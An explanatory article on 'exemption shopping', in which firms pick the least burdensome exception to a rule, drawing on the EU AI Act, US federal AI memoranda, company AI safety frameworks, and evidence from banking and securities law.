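# Exemption Shopping in AI Safety Rules: How Actors Choose Among Several Exceptions

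## What exemption shopping is

Exemption shopping is choosing among several exceptions to a rule by how little each one requires rather than by which one fits the case. It can arise wherever a rule has more than one exception, as many AI safety rules do. Laws contain exclusions, waivers and grace periods, and AI companies' own safety policies can contain clauses that let the company relax those policies.

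Suppose a hospital group has bought an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. National law requires an independent test, with published results, before any AI system that influences treatment goes into use, and the test takes nine months. The law has three exceptions. The first covers systems that do only "preparatory" work. The hospital decides whether its system qualifies and keeps a two-page assessment on file, with no expiry date. The second allows an untested six-month pilot on a limited number of patients, if a named official signs for it and patients can opt out. The third lets the health ministry permit use for ninety days during a staffing emergency while the test goes ahead, if the hospital submits a reasoned request, which the ministry publishes. The hospital does have a staffing emergency. Its nurses follow the ranking almost every time, so the system's work is hard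 to describe as "preparatory". The hospital's lawyers compare the paperwork for each exception and choose the first.

Suppose instead the system only turned handwritten admission notes into typed ones. The same two pages would be correct, and the hospital would have used the exception as the legislature intended. It would have saved just as much time and money, and the only difference is that the exception would fit the system.

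A route is any way of putting a system into use under a set of rules, including full compliance. An exception is a route that removes, reduces or postpones the full requirement. The burden of a route is the paperwork, proof, delay, publicity and remaining duties it involves for its user, plus the risk that someone later reverses the decision.

### Where the term stops

A hospital that skipped the test and claimed no exception would break the law, as would one that lied in its assessment. An exemption shopper has at least an arguable claim to the exception it uses. It can be hard to tell shopping from lying, though, because whether the claim is arguable may become clear only when an authority asks for the file.

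Exemption shopping also differs from lobbying for a new exception, because an exemption shopper chooses among exceptions that already exist. In 2005 the US Congress exempted the fluids used in hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting natural gas, from part of the Safe Drinking Water Act. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of exceptions in US federal law, attributes this new exception to pressure from gas producers and not to any finding that the fluids were safe.

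The term also does not cover moving to another country with lighter rules. That is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays much the same. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) counts the cross-border mobility of corporations among its examples. The two ideas overlap. Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) describes arbitrage as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment, and the hospital exploited a gap of that kind. But the hospital stayed under the same law and only chose a description, without rearranging its activity.

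Exemption shopping is hardest to distinguish from the proper use of an exception. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defends waivers in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) because general laws sometimes fit a situation badly and emergencies can make compliance impossible. It also advises agencies that have granted many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation. Frequent use of an exception may therefore be a sign of a badly written rule rather than gaming.

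A large saving of time is also weak evidence of exemption shopping. Boeing brought its 737 MAX to market under an amended type certificate, which typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new aircraft type. Coglianese and his co-authors treat this as a case of a bypassed obligation. The years saved certainly gave Boeing a motive, but they do not show whether an amended certificate was the wrong one for a new version of an existing aircraft. To call a choice exemption shopping, an observer needs evidence that another route fitted better and that the actor passed it over because of its burden.

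### The rules that the exceptions belong to

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The company tests a model for particular abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and compares the results with a capability threshold, the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds the matching safeguards and then decides whether to proceed with development or release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework requires protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, including automatic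 filters, access controls and measures against theft. The company tests the model, interprets the results and makes the decision, so it can be lenient at any of these steps. Anthropic itself argued that its older framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Public AI rules commonly sort systems by the risk of their use. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, attaches its main safety and documentation duties to "high-risk AI systems", and attaches transparency duties to certain other systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that must undergo outside assessment under EU product law, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk, in principle, if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. For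 US federal agencies, the strict category is "high-impact AI", which the White House budget office defined in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the core of the definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with legal, material or similar effects. Agencies must follow minimum risk-management practices for these uses. Because the duties under both regimes depend on the category, actors have a reason to contest how a system is classified.

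### Kinds of exception

Coglianese and colleagues divide exceptions into carveouts and dispensations. A carveout is written into the rule and covers everyone who meets its terms. A dispensation comes later, when an official lifts an existing duty for one person or firm. A shopper therefore needs an official's approval to get a dispensation but can often use a carveout without anyone's approval.

The least visible carveouts are limits of scope. Bradford (2004) observes that a rule about "all green objects" implicitly exempts objects of every other colour. When the regulated actor decides whether its own object is green, the exception works by self-classification. The amended AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits this for the uses in Annex III. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk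 because it poses no significant risk of harm and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. A provider cannot reach this conclusion about a system that profiles individuals. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research.

Other carveouts depend on a number. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, requires only businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to insure them. AI rules can set a similar threshold by a developer's revenue or by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A number leaves less room for argument than a word like "preparatory", but activity can still move to the exempt side of it. Kaplow (2019) argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempting small firms channels additional harmful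 activity to them.

A waiver is a named official's decision that an actor need not meet a requirement that applies to it. ACUS uses "waiver" only for powers that Congress has expressly granted and "exemption" for implied ones, but ordinary usage is looser. Under M-25-21, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a specific requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The officer can also certify a pilot programme of limited scale and duration as exempt.

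Some exceptions only delay when a rule takes effect. An extension moves a deadline, and grandfathering keeps what already exists under the old rules, as the US Clean Air Act of 1970 did when it applied certain pollution limits only to new or significantly modified plants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, does both. It postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product law. It also clarified that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, every later unit of the same type and model stays under the old rules until the provider changes the design significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch before that date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

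Emergency permission allows a system to be used before the usual checks are complete. In medicine, an emergency use authorisation temporarily permits the use of a medical product in a declared emergency on less evidence than approval requires. The AI Act's counterpart, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, allows a national market surveillance authority to admit a specific high-risk system for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, while the conformity assessment is still under way. That assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, the legislators allowed this because rapid availability of new technology may be crucial for health and safety.

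Competitor clauses are among the exemptions that matter most in company safety frameworks. They let a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Anthropic's earlier framework had such a clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

The other is amendment of the rule by the actor it binds. A firm that wants a law changed can only lobby for it, but a company that wrote its own framework can change it directly, so amendment is one more route. Anthropic took this route in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively, but judged an open amendment preferable to keeping the commitment and then invoking the competitor clause, which would have tempted the company to argue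 that the added risk was small. Amending a rule in public may be more candid than invoking an exception, even though it frees the company from more than the exception would.

### Measuring burden

Comparing routes means asking who decides, on what proof, how publicly, for how long, and with which duties left standing.

The actor, an official inside its organisation, or an outside authority may decide whether an exemption applies. Under the AI Act, a provider classifies its own system but needs a public authority's agreement for emergency permission. The US waiver falls in between, because the Chief AI Officer who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system. On a larger scale, the Secretary of Homeland Security waived more than two dozen laws so that the federal government could extend its own border wall.

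The proof required for an exemption ranges from an assertion to a demonstration. The US Federal Communications Commission may waive any of its regulations for "good cause". The Federal Aviation Administration has granted drone operators waivers when it found their alternative methods as safe as the ones in the rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States favours the stricter model and encourages agencies to let applicants show that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that classifies its own system as not high-risk must document its assessment beforehand, but national authorities see the document only if they request it.

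Exemptions vary just as much in how public they are. ACUS recommends that agencies explain individual waivers in writing and, where practicable, publicly. Coglianese and colleagues searched official sources and found that agencies rarely publish the dispensations themselves there. M-25-21 is stricter on this point than the memorandum it replaced. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that M-25-21 explicitly requires agencies to publicly disclose any waiver they grant.

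The US waiver needs certification every year, and the officer can revoke it. The EU's emergency permission lasts for a limited period. Self-classification under the AI Act has no end date.

An exception rarely removes every duty, and those that remain are easy to overlook. A US pilot program must still follow the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. A provider that has classified its system as not high-risk must still register it in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment kept this requirement, which its text describes as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information the provider has to enter. An exception can therefore become less burdensome to use without any change in its scope.

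These answers do not combine into a single score, so which exception is "lightest" depends partly on who is choosing. The invented case was easy because the hospital's two-page assessment was lighter than the other options on every count. Real routes tend to be lighter in some ways and heavier in others. A waiver may spare an agency months of testing but require a public disclosure that the agency dreads more, while a young company short of cash might gladly accept the disclosure.

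### Where the evidence comes from

Exemption shopping has no settled literature of its own, and there is less research on exceptions in general than their number would suggest. Coglianese and colleagues found, by a conservative count, that US federal law contains one word that alleviates an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They knew of no earlier work that had put carveouts and dispensations into a common framework. Their count shows that exceptions are common, but it does not show whether actors choose among them according to how burdensome each one is.

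Bradford comes closer to the behaviour itself. On the traditional view, an exemption is justified when regulating the exempt group would cost more than it would bring. Bradford replaces this with a stricter test, which in symbols reads

C > B + T

where C is the cost of regulating the exempt firms, B is the benefit of regulating them, and T is the transaction cost of having the exemption at all. T includes the cost of specifying the exemption, of enforcing its limits, of informing third parties, and of strategic behaviour by those who want to qualify. Exemption shopping belongs under the last of these. An exception that looks worthwhile when only the intended users take it can fail the test once others take it too.

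Evidence on how large that cost is in practice is scattered across research on banking, securities and trade, the history of medical approval, the records of public agencies and employers, and the texts of company frameworks. Direct evidence from AI law is still limited, partly because the EU's main high-risk duties do not begin to apply until December 2027.

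## How an actor chooses among exceptions

Firms that face a regulation tend to take the path that costs them least. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, start from that premise in a study of how companies might avoid the EU AI Act while keeping to its wording. A simple formula makes the premise precise enough to calculate with:

cost of a route = filing + delay + publicity + remaining duties + (chance of being overruled × penalty)

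The penalty covers everything the actor would lose if an authority rejected its claim, including any fine, the withdrawal of the system and the expense of complying after all. These losses have no common scale, so the actor must estimate the total itself. It works out the total for each available route, including full compliance, and chooses the route with the lowest, so a set of rules is only as strict as the least burdensome route available to the actor.

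Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's fines go up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. In their view, the cost of compliance gives firms a reason to avoid the requirements, and the fines give them a reason to do so lawfully. However, the formula multiplies a fine by the chance of receiving it, so a very large fine that nobody expects to pay adds almost nothing to a route's cost.

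### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to use a high-risk AI system. Full compliance costs 10. A waiver costs 4 to file and 3 in publicity, for a total of 7. Self-classification as low-risk costs 1 to write up and carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 20, for an expected total of 3. An audit always exposes a wrong classification, so the chance of being overruled equals the audit rate.

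| Situation | Full compliance | Waiver | Self-classification | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 7 | 3 | Self-classification |
| Waiver's burden doubled | 10 | 14 | 3 | Self-classification |
| Audit rate raised to 40% | 10 | 7 | 9 | Waiver |
| Both changes together | 10 | 14 | 9 | Self-classification |
| Waiver doubled, audit rate 50% | 10 | 14 | 11 | Full compliance |

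Doubling the waiver's burden alone doesn't change the company's choice, because the company was not going to use the waiver. Raising the audit rate does change it, since the two exceptions cost the same at 30% and the waiver costs less at 40%. If the regulator then doubles the waiver's burden, the company goes back to self-classification. The company chooses full compliance only when every exception costs more than 10, which here requires a waiver cost above 10 and an audit rate above 45%.

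If the system really is low-risk, self-classification is correct and an audit will confirm it, so the company pays 1 no matter how often the regulator audits.

If the regulator instead adds paperwork that raises the cost of the self-assessment by 5, and leaves the audit rate at 10%, the company with the high-risk system faces a cost of 8 and moves to the waiver. But the company with the low-risk system now pays 6 instead of 1. The difference between the two companies' costs is the chance of being overruled times the penalty, so it stays at 2. A 40% audit rate raises it to 8. Audits therefore separate deserving from undeserving users of an exception, and added paperwork does not, unless it requires evidence that only a deserving user can supply at low cost.

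*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models this choice for people whom an algorithm scores, such as loan applicants. A rejected applicant can earn the missing points honestly or fake them. The total cost of faking is its direct cost plus the chance of detection times what the applicant stands to lose. In the paper's example, the least costly honest option is earning a credential, at 0.6. Faking income has a direct cost of 0.3, faking a statement of assets has a direct cost of 0.2, and an applicant who is caught loses 2. When the lender checks 5% of claims, faking assets has the lowest total cost, 0.3. When it checks 40%, faking income costs 1.1 and faking assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The paper is theoretical and deals with false data, whereas an exemption shopper usually has an arguable legal claim, but the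 comparison of costs works the same way in both cases.

Their analysis also explains why regulators may find it hard to close off several exceptions. An applicant with two ways to cheat stops only when neither is worthwhile, so checking one is more useful if the lender also checks the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when the lender can do only limited checking and applicants have overlapping ways to cheat, choosing what to check is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. A regulator with few inspectors and many overlapping exceptions has a similar problem.

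Audits can also harm deserving users, because inspectors make mistakes. If one audit in ten of a low-risk system wrongly found it high-risk, a 40% audit rate would raise the deserving company's cost from 1 to 1.8. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when checks can wrongly flag honest applicants, the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters cheating, because a higher rate harms only honest applicants. Applicants in the model respond to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 10% chance of losing 80 deters them as much as a 40% chance of losing 20. But an honest applicant who is wrongly flagged loses four times as much under the harsher penalty.

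### What changes the cost in practice

An actor's choice depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to be overruled. A company that is sure nobody will ask for its file will behave as if the audit rate were zero, whatever the true rate is.

The true audit rate also varies between companies. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that enforcers often concentrate on the most egregious breaches, perhaps because those cases are easier to prove or bring in more money. Penalties may also increase the further a breach is from what the law allows. A company whose claim is wrong but arguable can therefore expect fewer audits and a smaller penalty than one whose claim is absurd. This makes exemption shopping less risky than open evasion, even where the law forbids both.

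Some routes depend on another person's consent. Suppose that officials grant only half of all waiver requests, and that publicity follows only when they grant one. In the third row of the table, applying for a waiver costs a company 4 whatever the outcome. The company then has an even chance of incurring either 3 for publicity or 9 for falling back on self-classification. The waiver's expected cost rises from 7 to 10, so self-classification, at 9, again has the lowest cost. Stricter waiver decisions can therefore lead companies to choose self-classification, which no official supervises.

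An actor can also pay to change a system so that an exception becomes available. Yew and colleagues describe how an actor could add a "human veneer" to an AI system, meaning a person who reviews its output, so that the system arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition. They object that the reviewer may not reduce the risk, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice. The formula should include the cost of such a redesign along with the filing cost.

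When an exemption is very easy to request, only the eligibility conditions can screen applicants. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited industrial plants to email requests for presidential exemptions from certain air pollution rules. *Even More Permission to Pollute?* (Barrett, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) found that the eligible plants released more harmful pollutants than other plants and broke air pollution law more often.

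### The economic case for exemptions

A regulator could prevent exemption shopping by abolishing every exception. Economists have given several reasons for keeping some, and each depends on what the regulator can observe.

The most familiar reason is that small firms pay more for each unit of output to comply. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, divides the cost of a regulation into a fixed part, such as learning what the rule requires, and a part that grows with the size of the firm. The benefit grows with size too, since a rule against pollution prevents little harm at a factory that makes little. If both relationships are straight lines, an exemption makes sense for any firm whose size is below

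fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit − variable cost per unit)

In an invented example with a fixed cost of 100, a benefit of 3 per unit and a variable cost of 1 per unit, the limit is 50 units. Bradford shows that such a limit exists whenever compliance has a fixed cost, even if small firms cause more than their share of harm. The evidence for fixed costs is fairly good. Bradford cites an estimate that US federal regulation in 2000 cost $6,975 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 employees, 60% more than in larger firms.

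Bradford assumes that the regulation as a whole is worth having and, at first, that a small-business exemption has no transaction costs of its own. Once those costs are counted, the exemption may or may not be worthwhile.

Bradford also argues that the relevant cost to a firm is that of its cheapest response, which may be to close or merge. In one example, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 per firm. Those figures would favor an exemption, but the firms could merge for 50 and then comply together for 350. The rule would then cost 400 and yield a benefit of 450, for a net gain of 50. An exemption would forgo that gain by giving the firms a cheaper option than merging.

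Kaplow studies what happens when firms can change their size to qualify for an exemption. In the model, a rule applies only to firms whose output exceeds a threshold, and compliance reduces the harm from each unit of output without eliminating it. The most efficient firms produce above the threshold and comply. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the threshold, some after cutting their output to get there. The least efficient firms would produce below the threshold even without the rule.

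It might seem obvious that society loses when a firm shrinks to escape a rule. Kaplow shows that it may gain. Suppose a complying firm makes 100 units that each cause harm of 1, and that without the rule each unit would cause harm of 2. If the firm cuts its output to an exempt 40 units, total harm falls from 100 to 80. If the threshold is 60 units, harm rises to 120. (The figures are invented.)

Kaplow finds that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is. A firm on the verge of shrinking to qualify for an exemption is indifferent between shrinking and staying large, so its savings on compliance would equal its lost profit. These cancel out, leaving the change in harm as the immediate effect on society.

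These results assume that the government sees each firm's output exactly, so no firm can misreport and the chance of being overruled does not affect its choice. That is a fair approximation for a rule based on the number of employees, but much less so for a rule that depends on whether an AI system does "preparatory" work.

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes* (Kaplow, 2013), an earlier version of the work, adds a tax on each unit of output equal to the harm it causes, with a higher rate for exempt output. Firms can then choose whether to submit to the regulation, and their choices are the best ones for society. Choosing the cheapest route is harmless if the price of each route includes the harm it still causes. The exceptions in AI rules carry no such charge, so an actor that compares their costs leaves out most of the harm to others.

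Mungan (2011), in *Welfare Enhancing Regulation Exemptions*, proposes selling exemptions. A firm could buy one that protects it from punishment for breaking a rule, but not from punishment for any harm that results. Mungan's example is an accounting rule meant to prevent fraud. The sanction is $200,000 for breaking the rule and $1 million for fraud, and the authorities detect half of the cases of each. If a firm ignores the rule, the chance that its employees commit fraud is 30% at firm A and 10% at firm B.

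Without a pass, firm A's expected punishment for ignoring the rule is $220,000, including $70,000 for harmless violations. Firm B's is $140,000, including $90,000 for harmless violations. A pass removes only the punishment for harmless violations, so at a price of $80,000 it is worth buying for firm B but not for firm A. The regulator does not need to know in advance which firm is safer, because only the safer firm buys a pass.

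The scheme works only if the authorities can observe harm and trace it to the firm that caused it. Mungan doubts that this holds for many environmental rules, since it is hard to tell whether a particular act of waste disposal hurt anyone. The same doubt applies to many uses of AI. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that the system was involved. Mungan also notes that setting the right price could require expensive research, and that the gains would have to exceed the cost of running the scheme.

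Waivers raise a further difficulty because an official decides who gets one. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues, in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, model a regulator who can relax a pollution limit for individual firms. If the law imposes one limit on very different polluters, a fully informed official who wants what is best for society can grant waivers to those with the highest costs and achieve the same environmental quality at lower cost. An official captured by the industry can use the same power to allow too much pollution. The researchers add in an article for *Resources* that variances under the US Clean Water Act, temporary exemptions from its tighter limits, require no cost-benefit analysis, so there is no empirical basis for arguing that they benefit society.

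Self-classification fits this body of theory badly because the regulator does not directly observe the system's risk, the harm may stay hidden, and no informed official reviews the claim before use. The case for self-classification has to rest on the savings for systems that really are low-risk, and on enough auditing to keep other systems out of the low-risk category.

### How to detect exemption shopping

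An observer who suspects shopping can begin by counting how many actors take each route. At a 10% audit rate in the worked example, every company chooses self-classification, whether or not its system is low-risk, so the count would be the same in a market full of harmless systems as in one full of exemption shoppers. The observer also needs an independent estimate of how many systems fit the exception. If specialists read a random sample of files and judge that 60 systems in 100 are low-risk, while companies claim that all 100 are, that leaves 40 claims to explain, some of which will be honest mistakes.

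The sample has to be random. If inspectors pick the most suspicious files, as Baker and Raskolnikov suggest enforcers tend to do, the share of claims they reject will overstate the problem among all users.

More can be learned when only one burden changes. Suppose 100 companies face the burdens in the table. Sixty have low-risk systems and deserve to self-classify, and 40 have high-risk systems and don't. When the audit rate rises from 10% to 40%, the 40 high-risk companies leave self-classification and the 60 low-risk ones stay. If the regulator instead adds 7 to the paperwork burden, the waiver becomes less burdensome for all 100, and their departure shows only that forms are a burden. Changing the audit rate is therefore the better test, provided that inspectors rarely reject a correct claim.

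A lack of movement proves little. Doubling the waiver's burden in the starting position moves nobody, although 40 of the companies are shopping.

Changes in burden usually happen together. New guidance may arrive in the same month as new inspectors, for example, so it helps to compare groups that face different audit rates at the same time. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if two populations have the same costs and the same scoring rule, but only one cheats, a difference in checking or penalties can explain this, while a model based on costs alone cannot. Two EU countries that enforced the same provisions of the AI Act at different audit rates might offer such a comparison, provided that companies in both had similar costs. The companies' behaviour alone could not establish that.

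When an exception depends on a number, the usual sign of exemption shopping is bunching, with unusually many cases just under the threshold and unusually few just above it. Kaplow's model predicts this pattern, and he cites research on distortions from French labour rules that start at fifty employees. AI rules that use compute thresholds could also produce bunching, but only a few companies train the largest models, so a cluster of two or three cases may be chance.

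Bunching shows that a burden affects behaviour, but not that anyone used the wrong exception. A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees meets the terms of an exemption for firms with fewer than 50. It has changed its activity to qualify, and in Kaplow's model such a change can benefit the public. A firm that splits in two on paper but keeps operating as one is a different case, because its activity has not changed.

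An exception that depends on how a system is described has no threshold at which cases could bunch. The closest equivalent is a change in wording. If a company advertised its system as deciding which patients to treat first, then began calling it an aid to preparation after the law took effect, an observer should ask whether the software changed too.

Heavy use of a light exception does not alone prove shopping. Legislators often make an exception light because they expect many harmless cases to use it, such as the system in the worked example that pays 1. Companies may also choose the route their lawyers already know, or misread an unclear rule in good faith. Yew and colleagues cite Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research as a historical example of the misuse of exemptions. To judge that case, an observer has to know how many whales the research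 required. For an AI system, the corresponding evidence is what the system does in use and whether another route would have fitted it better.

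## Evidence from banking, securities and trade law

Banks, companies that sell securities and governments that protect industries from imports have chosen among lighter and heavier rules for decades, often enough for researchers to count the choices. The tax law scholar Victor Fleischer offered a general theory of such choices in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, December 2010). He argued that a deal's legal treatment can differ from its economic substance because several legal forms can produce a similar economic result. An investor who wants the income and risk of an asset can buy it, lease it for many years, contract to buy it later, or combine two option contracts. If the law treats these forms differently, the investor can pick the one with the lightest treatment and hardly change the underlying business.

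In Fleischer's account, the government is a third party to every deal but takes no part in the negotiations. It sets its terms in advance, through statutes and regulations, and normally can't change them while the buyer and seller are bargaining. If their lawyers can structure the deal to reduce tax or disclosure, the buyer and seller can split the saving, which comes out of the government's share. Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to close the price gap it exploits, but Partnoy argues that the difference in regulatory cost behind regulatory arbitrage can persist however many people exploit it.

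Fleischer cites an early example of regulatory arbitrage from ancient Rome, where small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no taxes, then kept farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed this in 368. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, objects to applying the term to all legal avoidance since antiquity, because doing so encourages the belief that regulation is futile. Murray traces the term to debates about offshore finance and argues that economics and technology have since made this kind of calculation, once marginal to compliance work, central to it.

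Fleischer names five constraints that keep people from exploiting these common gaps: law, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. Courts can deny favourable tax treatment to a deal that has no economic substance apart from the tax saving. Transaction costs matter because the form with the lightest rules is often a worse way of doing business. A company that would be easiest to govern as a Delaware corporation may pay less tax as a Bermuda one, but the move makes sense only if the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of running the company. Fleischer cites work by Gilson, Scholes and Wolfson on corporate takeovers, which found that companies achieve far less than all the tax gains open to them. He has less faith in ethics, and responded "Not likely" to President Obama's 2010 call for bank executives to pay a new tax rather than hire lawyers to avoid it.

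These constraints affect some firms more than others. Fleischer reports that established companies with strong governance plan more aggressively than start-ups because they can control the added transaction costs. Politically connected firms can also negotiate with agency lawyers over how a new structure will be treated. As a result, large parts of tax, banking and securities law become effectively optional for sophisticated clients. Fleischer interviewed about a dozen lawyers at leading New York firms where he already had contacts, and he presents the interviews as illustration, not data. He also thinks the right amount of regulatory arbitrage is above zero, since some of the rules that people avoid do more harm than good.

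Pollman, writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given its benefits. Her essay *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* adds two constraints from the technology industry. One is social licence, the public acceptance a company needs to keep operating. The other is bundling, which means that laws come with other laws and with resources such as skilled workers, so a company can rarely choose a light rule without the rest.

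### Banks and their supervisors

A US bank with a state charter has both a state and a federal supervisor. They take turns examining the bank at intervals fixed by law, and each rates its soundness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare the two supervisors. Both examine the same bank under the same rules, and the bank can't choose which one examines it. Its soundness may change between examinations, but there is no reason for it to change in step with the rotation, so a regular difference in ratings points to the supervisors.

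Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors then partly reversed this by upgrading more often. In the 2012 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal supervision. Bank failures were more frequent in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors. This last result is weaker evidence than the ratings because it compares different states, and a poor local economy could both cause failures and make a supervisor reluctant to downgrade.

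The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on their working paper. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks at the time, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. The rotation offers some protection against any resulting bias, since the researchers had no say in which supervisor examined which bank.

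In the terms of the cost model, a bank's chance of being overruled depended on which supervisor examined it, although the written rule was the same. A bank therefore had a reason to prefer one supervisor over another. The study can't show that any bank acted on that preference, because the fixed rotation that makes its evidence convincing also prevented banks from choosing their supervisor.

Banks do have a choice at an earlier point, since a bank's charter determines who supervises it. Henderson and Tung's *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage* describes banks' freedom to pick their regulators before the financial crisis as a race to the bottom, and proposes letting examiners pick the banks instead. A bank that changes its charter may not be seeking leniency, though. It may want powers that only the other charter gives, or may have outgrown its home state. Leniency is a likelier motive if the bank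 moves just after a downgrade, or just before one it has reason to expect. The new regulator may also refuse to cooperate. In October 2024 two banks that planned to merge, FirstSun and HomeStreet, disclosed that federal and Texas regulators wanted them to withdraw their applications for approval. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton discussed the case on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as a warning about using regulatory arbitrage as a merger strategy.

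A study of bank capital comes closer to observing a free choice. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses. From 1996 until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, almost any US bank could meet part of this requirement with trust preferred securities, which counted as capital although they otherwise resembled debt. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2014), in *Why Do Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?*, note that between 1996 and 2007 banks as a group used these securities to add to their regulatory capital while buying back more common stock than they issued.

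Many banks nevertheless did not use the option. The researchers' explanation is that a bank's choice depends on how much capital it would hold without the rule. Suppose the rule requires 8% (the figures are invented). A cautious bank that would hold 12% anyway has no use for a cheaper way to reach 8%. A bank that would rather hold 5% is constrained by the rule and has much to gain from one. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015), the published version of the study, supports this prediction. The banks that used the securities were the constrained ones. They were also riskier, did worse in the financial crisis and used several forms of regulatory arbitrage at once. Neither the expectation of a government rescue nor badly designed pay for managers was a main cause.

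So an exception can be cheap and open to nearly everyone and still attract only some of those who could use it. A cautious bank can comply fully at no cost, so the exception saves it nothing. This is worrying because the banks with the most to gain from the exception were those that wanted to take more risk than the rule allowed, which the rule was meant to prevent.

### Four ways to sell securities without registering

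A company that sells securities in the United States must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. The table lists four exemptions and their main conditions as of mid-2025. The amounts come from the SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2025) and exclude investment funds. An accredited investor is a person or institution that meets a test of wealth, income or expertise. About 13% of the US population qualifies.

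| Exemption | Main conditions | Most a company may raise in 12 months | Raised, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | No advertising; accredited investors plus at most 35 others; a short notice to the SEC | No limit | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c) | Advertising allowed; accredited investors only, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify their status; a short notice | No limit | $24 billion |
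| Regulation A | Open to the public; SEC staff review an offering document before sales begin | $20 million (Tier 1) or $75 million (Tier 2) | $1.2 billion |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | Open to the public through a registered online platform; a disclosure document and annual reports | $5 million | $235 million |

Rule 506(b), which requires very little paperwork, accounts for about 94% of the money in the table. Much of its lead comes from limits on how much companies can raise under some other exemptions, so it doesn't show that every company takes the lightest route. The SEC counted at most 841 new crowdfunding filings in any half-year from 2022 to mid-2025. If 1,700 companies a year had each raised the full $5 million, the total would have been $8.5 billion, about 2% of the figure for Rule 506(b). Rule 506(b) leads crowdfunding by about 1,600 to one in money raised, but only by between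 seven and ten to one in number of offerings, since US private companies made some 12,300 offerings under it in the year.

Rules 506(b) and 506(c) make a better comparison, because neither limits the amount raised and both require filing the same short notice. Companies raised almost 16 times as much under 506(b), and investment funds 19 times as much ($1.9 trillion against $100 billion). Burden could explain this, since a company that uses 506(c) may have to ask investors to prove that they are wealthy. But fit could explain it just as well, because 506(c) offers permission to advertise in return for the extra checking, and a company that already knows its investors doesn't need to advertise. The totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, though a change in the verification duty alone might.

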